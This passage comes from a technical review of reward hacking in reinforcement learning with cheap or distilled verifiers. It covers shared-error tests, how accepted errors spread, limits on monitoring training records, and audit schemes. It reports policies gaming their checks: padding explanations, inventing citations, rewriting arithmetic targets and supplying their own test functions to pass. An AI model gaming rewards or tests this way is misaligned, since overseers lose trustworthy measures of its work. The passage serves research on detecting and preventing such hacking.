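| Small model, 5% of the data | 78.4% | 42.6% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Small model, 20% | 83.9% | 52.7% | 87.6% | 76.8% |
| Small model, 80% | 91.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| Full Weaver | 93.4% | 73.2% | 94.9% | 90.2% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report in one place that the small model retains 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy, and in another that it retains 98.2%. The table gives 97% to 98%. These percentages make the small model look better than it is, because picking the first answer already retains 84% of Weaver's accuracy on MATH500. The small model keeps roughly 85% to 95% of the improvement that Weaver adds. With only 5% of the data, it is hardly better than no selection.

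The compute figures don't agree either. The paper reports a fall from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question and calls it a saving of 99.97%, or more than three orders of magnitude. That fall is 97.1%, a factor of 35, and a figure caption gives 97.3%. The 1.01 figure may include generating the answers, which would explain the discrepancy. The paper also says the small model uses 0.57% as much compute as generation. If generation takes about 1 exaFLOP, the small model adds 0.006, and the compute for verification alone falls by about 99.98%. A developer who also has to generate the answers would reduce total compute by about 97%.

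Weaver's verifiers consult no outside evidence, so the result can't show whether a small model preserves what a search or experiment adds. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used the small model to select from a fixed set of answers, not to train a policy. Shum's models A and B show that good selection doesn't guarantee a usable reward. A policy under training can learn to produce whatever the small model overrates, including kinds of answers absent from the original hundred.

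### Testing for shared errors

None of these measures shows whether the distilled model tends to accept the policy's mistakes in particular. That needs a separate test:

1. Collect wrong claims from the policy and equally hard wrong claims from a model in another family, preferably in answer to the same prompts.
2. Have people confirm that the claims are wrong, using better sources than the teacher's. If the teacher decided which claims were wrong, its own errors would drop out of the test.
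3. Run the teacher and the distilled model on both sets without indicating who wrote what.

Suppose the teacher accepts 50 of 1,000 wrong claims from the policy, and the distilled model accepts 200. At least 150 of those 200 are errors the teacher did not make. If the distilled model accepts only 100 of 1,000 equally hard wrong claims from the other family, it is twice as likely to accept a wrong claim when the policy made it. This is evidence that the distilled model's errors are not separate from the policy's.

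*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six, for 122,364 judgments in total. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers and how easy its own mistakes are to accept. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. In the invented example, the odds ratio is (200/800)/(100/900), or 2.25. A distilled model differs from the policy, so even a ratio near 2.3 would be a warning.

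The uncertainty in the twofold gap depends on how many prompts the claims come from, because errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's errors on eight answers to the same mathematics problem. With that correlation, eight answers give about as much information on the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1.6 to 2.5 if all the claims were independent, but from about 1.2 to 3.2 if the 1,000 claims in each set came in groups of eight with the same correlation. Using one claim per prompt avoids this correlation.

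Even a precisely measured gap can have several causes. The policy and the distilled model may have learned the same false facts, the distilled model may favour a familiar style, or the policy's mistakes may be more convincing. The second distilled model, built from another family's weights, helps test whether shared starting weights explain the gap. If it also accepts 200 and 100, they probably don't. If it accepts about 100 of each, they probably do. The teacher's results on both sets give another check on whether the claims were equally hard.

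The developer should also test the distilled model on correct claims. Suppose it accepts 900 of 1,000 correct claims from the policy and 800 from the other family. For both sources, its acceptance rate is then 70 percentage points higher for correct claims than for wrong ones. The model is more lenient towards the policy overall, but this does little harm in GRPO because every rollout in a group comes from the policy. If it instead accepts 800 correct claims from each, the difference for the policy is only 60 points, and the training signal is weaker. Jin and colleagues found both effects. Their models favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers on average, with wide variation between models.

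Finding no gap wouldn't prove independence. If both families learned the same popular myth, the distilled model would accept it from either. The test also uses claims the policy makes now, so it can't show what the policy will learn to write once the distilled model's scores become its reward.

### A short trial run

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests two checks that are closer to actual use: testing the verifier on outputs designed to score highly without succeeding, and examining the policy trained on its scores. For a factual reward model, these outputs might include vague answers, true but irrelevant facts, and invented details stated confidently.

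Shum and colleagues ran the second check with four rewards. One used only the tests, and another used only the finished reward model. A third added the model's score, between 0 and 1, to a test reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and −0.5 for an unfinished attempt. The fourth was a poorly calibrated reward model trained on 5,000 sessions, which was about as good as the finished model at best-of-n selection. The table shows the share of problems solved on benchmarks other than the main one.

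| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Reward model only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On the main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The combination still runs the tests on every attempt, so it saves nothing, and its formula prevents the reward model from ranking a failed attempt above a successful one. The reward model alone is more relevant to distillation, and it roughly matched the tests on the other four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it improved faster than the tests at first but did worse later in training.

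A developer can run a shorter version of this trial and have the teacher check a few hundred rollouts at the end. A 50-step trial would have revealed that SWE-World's agent was submitting invalid fixes to the non-reasoning reward model, but it could miss a flaw that the policy takes several hundred steps to find.

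## What goes wrong when a policy is trained against the distilled model

A flaw too rare to show up in a short trial can dominate a longer run, because the policy determines which outputs the distilled model judges. Suppose the distilled model judges 950 of 1,000 rollouts correctly before policy training starts. Ten of its 50 mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts because they credit an encyclopedia. This flaw lowers accuracy by only one percentage point, but the ten rollouts score highly, so training makes similar ones more likely. If half of the policy's rollouts eventually give a wrong answer and credit an encyclopedia, the distilled model will be wrong at least half the time, even though its weights haven't changed.

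In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a verifier improved it on fixed data but made it a worse reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A rule-based program compared each answer with the solution, and a small language model rechecked the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning the small model raised its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The policy trained with the original small model reached an average accuracy of 57.3%. The policy trained with the fine-tuned model peaked at 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% from rules alone, because the policy had learned to produce patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted as correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the verifier's reward diverged from a GPT-4o reference at around step 450, so a 50-step trial would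 probably not have revealed the problem. Verifiers that gave a verdict without written reasoning were much more resistant to such patterns.

A policy learns to exploit only some of a verifier's errors. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic experiments in which researchers planted a fault in the verifier. When the fault made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python", the policy ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

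### How accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process for a verifier that accepts or rejects each output. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout, and q the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the probability of a correct rollout is p(1 − q). Here is an example of what training might do:

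| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, p (the average reward) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of accepted rollouts that are wrong, q | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Correct, p(1 − q) | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Accepted errors, pq | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while correctness falls from 0.45 to 0.40. With p at 0.80, correctness falls below its starting level once q passes about 0.44. In general, if p′ and q′ are the rates at which p and q change, correctness is falling whenever

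p q′ > (1 − q) p′

The left side is the correctness lost as errors make up a larger share of accepted rollouts, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more rollouts. The training objective depends only on p, so it does not distinguish correct accepted rollouts from incorrect ones.

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues look at its log-odds, z = log(q / (1 − q)), which rises and falls with q. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probability of correct rollouts, accepted errors and rejected rollouts, respectively. Each is the direction in which a change to the policy's weights makes that group more probable fastest. Then

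z′ = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²]

Moya and colleagues call the term q‖h − g‖² hack bias. Accepted errors also receive reward, so they shift the update towards producing more of them, in proportion to their share. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases.

The other term, (h − g)·(g − n), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when an update that favours correct rollouts over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct rollouts. Suppose correct rollouts sound more like an encyclopedia than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound even more like one. Training on the correct rollouts strengthens that style, which makes the accepted errors even more probable. If leakage is negative enough, q falls.

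In the example above, much of the increase in q has to come from leakage. Moya and colleagues consider a policy with only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each. In that case q grows only if the accepted error is already more probable than the correct output. The example starts with the accepted error at 0.05 and the correct output at 0.45, so q would fall. A language model's outputs share weights, so q can change in other ways. In simulations with a simple policy, correctness improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5. Starting with few accepted errors helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay rare.

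The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The task made cheating unusually easy, and the researchers had first taught the model to give wrong answers that the verifier would accept as often as it gave correct ones. The experiment shows how far reward and correctness can diverge, but not how often this happens in practice.

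### What the training record cannot show

A developer might hope to notice the problem in the training record, which can include every prompt, rollout, reward and weight update. Moya and colleagues prove that the record is not enough, for three purposes:

- **Detection.** No monitor that uses only the record can reliably tell whether there are any accepted errors.
- **Identification.** Even if the developer knows that some accepted rollouts are wrong, no monitor can guarantee to pick them out.
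- **Control.** No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct rollouts rarer.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every rollout the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and produces the same rollouts. Because the two records are identical, a monitor that reads them must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither. For control, the proof swaps the correct rollouts with the accepted errors, so an update that removed errors in the original world would now remove correct answers. A penalty for moving away from the original policy doesn't solve this, because it too depends only on the policy and the verifier.

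These results concern guarantees, so a monitor may still work well on a particular task if the developer knows something about the task beyond the rewards. For example, if the distilled model accepts eight rollouts that give the engraver eight different birth years, at least seven must be wrong because a person is born only once. In general, the missing information has to come from fresh correctness labels, which Moya and colleagues also use to correct the policy's updates. The labels used to train the distilled model are a poor substitute because they describe outputs from before the policy changed.

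### From accept-or-reject to a graded score

The analysis assumes continuous training on exact gradients, with a fixed verifier that gives only two verdicts and never rejects a correct answer. A distilled model breaks at least the last two assumptions, because it outputs a probability and sometimes gives correct answers low scores.

If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the probability of a correct rollout is p(1 − q) plus the probability that a rollout is correct but rejected. Training can shrink this second term enough to reduce overall correctness, even if accepted errors also become rarer. The town hall's little-known architect is an example of a correct answer at risk of rejection, since a judge working from memory gave the right name a score of only 0.2.

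A graded score also breaks the tie between correct rollouts and wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Suppose two correct rollouts score 0.85 and two wrong ones score 0.95. A yes-or-no verifier that accepted all four would give them equal rewards, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. With graded scores, the group-relative advantages are −1 for the correct rollouts and +1 for the wrong ones, so training replaces correct answers with errors. If the scores were swapped, training would remove the errors instead.

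The impossibility argument still applies, since it requires only that the scores be the same whichever answers are correct. If a calibrated model scores each rollout in a set at 0.9, the developer can estimate that a tenth of them are wrong. This estimate becomes unreliable during training, because the developer measured the calibration on earlier outputs and training selects for outputs that the model overrates.

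### Which faults a policy exploits

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true quality of each rollout exactly, which most experiments can only estimate. The policy, Qwen3-4B, explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible cases. The program goes through them to find which features determine a decision. The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of needed features that are cited).

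They then built seven kinds of faulty verifier, measured each one's selection error, and trained the policy against each for 150 steps. Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, so it is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for one that guesses. The true score started at 0.731. Where the last column shows two numbers, they are the results of two runs.

| Verifier | What it rewards or gets wrong | Selection error | True score after training |
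|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing wrong | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards features that settle the decision, ignores extra ones | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards needed features, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature with this probability | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
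| Noise, 30% | Same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. Citing every feature always settles the decision, so the policy padded its explanations with extra features. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while it fell in the runs with exact rewards. On new cases, the sufficiency verifier gave the first of these policies a score of 0.940 when its true score was 0.667. The recall-only verifier gave 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. Search-Gen-V's checklist reward has the same weakness because it ignores false additions.

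Three faults did little or no harm. The verifier with outdated rules gave scores more than 0.3 below the true ones, yet policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on exact rewards. It still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and group-relative training depends mostly on order. The same was true of the language-model judge, although Arunkumar and colleagues ran it only once. The coarse verifier did slightly worse in one of its two runs.

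Outcome-only rewards failed differently. Nearly every rollout already contained the right decision, so almost all the rewards were 1 and the advantages were 0. The policy received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and its true score fell slightly below its starting value. A distilled model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so training against one would usually amplify tiny differences instead of stopping, as with the engraver's birth years.

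For the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. The policy can learn to produce explanations that are overrated, whereas underrating mostly wastes good examples. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and another model family. The sufficiency verifier led to a lower final score than exact rewards in all ten repeat runs, but the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it, so the size of the damage is hard to predict from these experiments. Most of the faults were also deliberate simplifications, and a distilled model may combine several of them.

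### Errors that are harmless or helpful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) finds two kinds of reward error that usually do no harm in training. If an output's wrong score is below the policy's average reward, training makes the output less likely anyway, so the exact score hardly matters unless the output is the best answer available. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also has little effect, but the longer the training, the rarer the output must be at the start for this to hold.

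An error in the learned reward can even help if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. For example, a policy asked about an engraver might usually state only that the engraver made prints, and occasionally give the right birth year. A fair reward might score the vague answer 0.8 and the complete one 1. Because the vague answer is common, training can reinforce it until the complete answer almost disappears, and the policy can then take a very long time to recover. A reward that wrongly gave the vague answer a very low score would steer the policy directly to the complete one.

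Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that don't influence one another. The result also requires the mediocre output to be much more probable than the best one, and the best one to have some chance of appearing. If the policy never gives the right year, a low score for the vague answer only makes guessing more likely.

A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-1.7B was trained to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, a partial reward, with half given for each instruction, could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. If the two were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where only the partial reward worked.

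The same analysis helps explain why accuracy on a fixed test set predicts training results so poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. They adjusted the usual measure of ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes that are harmless under their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

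### Signs to watch for in factual tasks

A policy can reduce its errors by making fewer or vaguer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this as a common failure in its experiments. Adding a reward for answers that a language model judged more informative barely raised the number of claims. The likely reason is that the original model's longer answers contained so many errors that the judge still preferred the short ones.

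The extreme case in the tests by Amatya and colleagues was FAITH, a method built around short answers. The model trained with it wrote biographies containing an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Precision rose slightly, from 0.351 to 0.374, so a developer who looked only at precision would have seen an improvement, even though recall fell from 0.472 to 0.019.

Counting claims doesn't reveal vagueness, because "she worked in the nineteenth century" and "she was born in 1851" both count as one. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two people rated the level of detail in biographies and judged a model fine-tuned for factuality to be vaguer than the original. That model learned from selected examples rather than a reward, but the same measurement would work during reinforcement learning. Counting the dates, numbers and names in each answer takes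 less effort.

**A shift to famous facts.** Training may push a policy toward famous but irrelevant facts, though the evidence is indirect. The closed-book model in the engraver example gave its highest score to such a fact. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward designed by Chen and colleagues rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. After training with that reward, 36% of biographies contained such claims, but the share was at least as high for the other methods that wrote long answers. The reward therefore creates the incentive, but the result doesn't show that training caused a shift. To check for a shift, a developer can track how often answers to a fixed set of prompts about obscure people give the requested fact. They can also track the popularity of the people and places that the answers mention.

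A distilled model that can't look up sources may reward citations even when the sources don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested language models from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, on 900 questions. Overall, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in the post-trained models but not in most of the raw ones. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations.

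This doesn't prove that rewards caused the model to invent sources. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may do so simply because the user asked for sources. A developer can test a distilled model more directly by deleting the citations from a few hundred rollouts and scoring them again. If the scores fall even though the claims are unchanged, the policy can earn reward by adding references.

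**A widening gap between distilled and teacher scores** is the most direct sign of reward hacking, but measuring it requires new teacher verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with a cheap verifier that agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of verdicts, and with a more expensive one that agreed on 92%. Under the cheap verifier, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. In one evaluation, the policy trained with the cheap verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the one trained with the more expensive verifier was still improving when training ended, at 0.316. *Checking the Checkers* looked in more detail at the criteria that a weak judge of medical answers newly credited as training went on. The share of these that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%.

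A constant gap between the distilled model's score and the verifier's does no harm in group-relative training. But if the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25 while the distilled score keeps rising, the policy is probably moving towards outputs that the distilled model overrates.

The gap can't reveal errors that the teacher also accepts, so people still need to check some claims against better sources, and reading for plausibility may not be enough. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, rewarding only accuracy. On questions involving false details that people spot easily, its error rate fell from 47% to 19%. On those involving details people often miss, such as whether a boat is made of wood, it fell only from 67% to 43%. A larger share of the remaining errors were therefore the kind that a quick human check would miss.

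## Spending a limited number of real verifications during training

A developer who trains against a distilled model still has to run the teacher on selected rollouts during training, because only fresh teacher labels can show which accepted rollouts are wrong. Each of these checks is called an audit. The developer has to decide which rollouts to audit, what reward to give an accepted rollout that an audit shows is wrong, and when to retrain the distilled model on the new labels.

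Suppose a training step has 256 rollouts in 16 groups of 16, and the distilled model scores 154 of them above the developer's acceptance threshold. Most audits go to accepted rollouts because training reinforces those. If the developer audits 30% of the accepted rollouts, the teacher judges 46 rollouts instead of 256. With the original VeriScore, 46 verdicts take 77 minutes of verifier time and cost about $120, compared with 7.1 hours and $660 for all 256. To keep up with a two-minute training step, the verifier has to handle about 40 answers at once instead of 213.

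A 15-minute experiment may finish too late to affect the rewards for that training step, but the developer can still use the result as a label to retrain the reward model.

### Random audits with inverse-probability weights

The simplest design audits each accepted rollout with the same probability p. Most accepted errors then escape and keep their full reward. Inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey sampling, compensates by making each caught error stand for 1/p errors. Let a be the reward for a pass, meaning a rollout that the cheap verifier accepts, and let c be the average reward the developer wants an accepted error to receive. An error that escapes keeps a, and a caught one receives

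a + (c − a) / p

One experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind KLCF) used a pass reward of 1.2, a target of −0.8 and an audit rate of 0.28. A caught error therefore received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. An accepted error received an average of 0.28 × (−5.94) + 0.72 × 1.2 = −0.8, which equals the target.

The correction is unbiased because averaging over the random choice of audits gives the same reward as auditing everything. If the training method only subtracts the group mean, the average update is also the same, since subtracting a mean is linear.

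GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this distorts the correction. Suppose a group of eight contains four accepted errors and four ordinary failures with a reward of 0.2. These are the advantages if the audits catch none, one or all of the errors:

| | Caught errors | Uncaught errors | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error caught | – | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| One caught, reward −5.94 | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 |
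| All four caught in a full audit, reward −0.8 each | −0.94 | – | +0.94 |

Li and colleagues divide by K − 1 instead of K when calculating a group's standard deviation, so these advantages are slightly smaller than in earlier examples. The huge penalty increases the standard deviation by which it is divided. However harsh the penalty, an advantage in a group of K cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for eight rollouts. The penalty also lowers the group mean, which raises the advantages of the three uncaught errors. Averaged over the possible audits, the advantages of the four errors add up to about +0.1, compared with −3.7 under a full audit. In single training runs with inverse-probability weighting, accepted errors fell to 0.8% of rollouts without division by the standard deviation but stayed at 19% with it.

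### What reward a caught error should receive

If a caught error gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, b, and every pass in a group is an error, then all the rewards equal b and every advantage is zero. In that case, the audit stops training from reinforcing the errors but doesn't discourage them.

Li and colleagues instead use the reflected penalty, 2b − a, which is as far below b as the pass reward a is above it. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.2, the penalty is −0.8. This exactly reverses the advantages in a group whose passes are all errors, as the last row of the table shows.

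The difference is large in practice. In one of the two tasks described below, Li and colleagues trained three times with each reward and audited every pass. Accepted errors still made up 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% of rollouts in the last ten steps when caught errors received b, but there were none in any run with the reflected penalty.

A harsh penalty also makes the teacher's mistakes more harmful. VeriScore marks many true claims "unsupported" because the snippets are inconclusive, and the reflected penalty would then punish a correct rollout more than an ordinary failure. A developer could reserve the reflected penalty for claims that the evidence contradicts and give b to claims without enough evidence.

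### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

An accepted error does more harm in some groups than in others. In a group of K rollouts with k passes, the advantage of each pass is √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)) when all the other rollouts receive b. For a group of sixteen:

| Passes in the group | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass | 3.75 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

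Li and colleagues sort the groups by their number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until they have checked a fixed share of all passes. They start there because the one verdict needed to audit a group with a single pass can reverse an advantage of 3.75, whereas each of the twelve verdicts needed for a group with twelve passes can reverse an advantage of only 0.56. If the next group doesn't fit in the remaining budget, they audit it with a probability that keeps the expected number of checks on target.

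They prove that this order minimizes the total advantage on accepted errors in a single update. The proof covers designs that audit whole groups, choose them only by pass count and use a fixed penalty. It also assumes that a verdict is worth no more in groups with many passes than in groups with few.

They tested the method on two tasks where a policy can cheat a low-compute check. In Countdown-Code, the policy must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression and the target in a file, and the check runs a test on that file, so the policy can pass by changing the target to whatever its expression equals. The teacher compares the file with the original numbers and target. In the LeetCode task, the policy solves programming problems, and it can pass by supplying its own test function, which the check then runs. The teacher runs the real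 tests. Both experiments lasted 40 steps and began when about a quarter of the rollouts were accepted errors. The policies were Qwen2.5-3B for Countdown-Code and Qwen3-4B for LeetCode.

On LeetCode, with a third of the passes audited and the reflected penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first cut accepted errors to at most 0.2% of rollouts in all three runs. The rate was 36–52% when random groups were audited, 46–56% when random single rollouts were audited, and 53% without audits. Starting with the groups with the fewest passes also used about half as many verdicts as either random design, because the audit budget was a share of the passes and shrank as the errors disappeared.

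On new LeetCode problems, 49–62% of the answers from policies trained with random group audits were wrong but accepted, compared with at most 0.3% for the fewest-first policies. Both kinds of policy were about equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the cheating.

Policies trained with random group audits also kept supplying their own tests, the habit that led to the errors. By the end of training, 84–95% of their rollouts did this, including nearly all of the correct ones. Correct solutions pass the audit, so training reinforces everything in them, including the tests. A policy that makes factual claims could likewise keep inventing citations if the claims are usually true.

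### Why unbiased corrections trained worse policies

For Countdown-Code, the table shows the first run of each design, with −0.8 as the penalty or the target. The audited share was 28% except in the last row. The last column compares accuracy on 1,000 new problems with that of the fewest-first policy.

| Design | Accepted errors, last ten steps | Teacher verdicts | Accuracy compared with fewest-first |
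|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.1% | 1,403 | – |
| Random groups | 50.1% | 2,368 | −5.3 points |
| Random rollouts, weighted rewards | 0.8% | 1,341 | −6.1 points |
| Random groups, weighted advantages | 2.2% | 1,429 | −8.0 points |
| Weighted advantages, more audits of groups with few passes | 0.3% | 1,498 | −1.2 points |
| Every pass audited | 0.1% | 5,089 | +2.1 points |

Weighting the advantages avoids the distortion from normalization. This design calculates a group's normalized advantages before and after the audit, then divides the change by the probability of auditing the group, so the average correction matches that of a full audit even in GRPO. Yet its accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points below that of fewest-first over three runs, and the design with weighted rewards was 6.1 to 11.8 points below.

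The full audit stayed within about two points of fewest-first in all three runs. Weighted advantages give the same update as a full audit on average, so Li and colleagues attribute the method's lower accuracy to noise in individual updates. Giving more of the audits to groups with few passes recovered most of the lost accuracy, though they tried this only once. With few audits, a biased correction can therefore work better than an unbiased one if it is less noisy.

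The budget can also be too small. On LeetCode, auditing 20% of the passes was enough, but with 10% the errors remained at 40–45%. A much harsher penalty at 10% kept errors low for about 15 steps, but then they returned. Li and colleagues could often predict such failures before training by calculating the total advantage on accepted errors over about 1,000 prompts. The sign of this total correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs. But the calculation requires teacher verdicts on all the passes in the sample. One Countdown-Code sample contained 5,250 passes, nearly four times as many as a whole fewest-first run audited, so the calculation would rarely be worthwhile with an expensive teacher.

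### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and use audits to correct the weight update. Let r be the direction in which a change to the weights raises the probability of acceptance fastest, and e the direction that does the same for accepted errors. Their method, projected audit correction, works as follows:

1. Estimate r from all the rewards.
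2. Estimate e from the errors that the audits catch, weighting each by the inverse of its audit probability.
3. Remove the part of e that lies along r.
4. Subtract a multiple of what remains from the ordinary update.

The correction added to the update is

u = −λ [e − (r·e / ‖r‖²) r]

where λ sets its strength. Because u is perpendicular to r, it doesn't change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. If the cheap verifier never rejects a correct answer, any fall in accepted errors that the correction causes comes with an equal rise in correct answers. The correction still has to be strong enough to outweigh the rewards that favour the errors.

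Moya and colleagues tested this correction on the digit-replacement task in which ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. With it, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted rollout and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them. The task suits the method unusually well because the audit labels were exact and the policy had already learned to produce correct solutions before reinforcement learning began. In simulations with a small neural network, auditing only a small fixed set of the errors left most of them in place.

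The correction did badly when Li and colleagues adapted it to Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy within one step, so they modified the projection to fit their optimizer. Accepted errors then rose to 65% of rollouts, compared with 15% without the projection. They point out that every step still rewards accepted errors, and the projected correction never directly opposes the reward. This was a single run, and the original guarantees don't apply to the modified method. A distilled model would also break the assumption about correct answers.

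### Letting the cheap verifier decide when to investigate

Another way to choose audits is to send a rollout to the teacher when the learned reward model is unsure. Bai and colleagues did this with their critic, which let a fixed number of experiments cover 2.75 times as many training steps.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge model to decide when to request an inspection of the live computer. The policy is an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation. The judge reads the agent's actions and last screenshots, then lists the conditions for success. It sends any conditions it can't settle to a second model, which inspects the computer and reports back. The judge can request up to two rounds of inspection.

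The judge first imitates about 1,270 checks by a larger model, then trains by reinforcement learning on real outcomes. A correct verdict earns +1 without an inspection and +0.7 with one. A wrong verdict earns −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one, and an unresolved verdict earns −1. Let s be the probability that the first verdict is right, and t the probability that the verdict is right after an inspection. Ignoring unresolved cases, the expected rewards are

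without inspection: s − 0.7(1 − s) = 1.7s − 0.7

with inspection: 0.7t − 0.3(1 − t) = t − 0.3

The judge does best to inspect when s < (t + 0.4)/1.7, where s is the chance that its first verdict is right and t is the chance that an inspection is right. If inspections are always right, the threshold for s is 82%. If they are right 80% of the time, it falls to 71%.

On a benchmark of desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the real outcomes 74% of the time without inspections and 82% of the time with up to two rounds of inspections. Within four attempts, an agent solved 43.9% of 280 tasks before training, 45.7% after training on an untrained judge's verdicts, and 47.1% after training on the trained judge's verdicts, a total gain of about nine tasks.

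While supplying rewards to the agent, the judge requested an inspection for only 4.3% of attempts, yet 18.6% of its verdicts were wrong. Even if every inspected verdict was wrong, the judge was confident enough to skip inspection and still wrong in at least 14% of attempts. At most 4.6% of its verdicts rejected a successful attempt, so most of its errors were accepting failed ones.

### Accept, appeal or abstain

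*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of not learning from a rollout. If the cheap verifier's score is high, the system applies the update. If the score is in a middle range and the budget allows, the system runs a second verifier and applies the update only if the two agree. Otherwise it skips the update. The researchers used a separate set of labelled examples to set the thresholds so that at most 8% of the applied updates should reinforce a wrong answer or discourage a right one.

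They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on school mathematics problems:

| Rule | Accuracy | Wrong direction, among applied updates | Relative verifier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every update | 70.5% | 9.1% | 1.00 |
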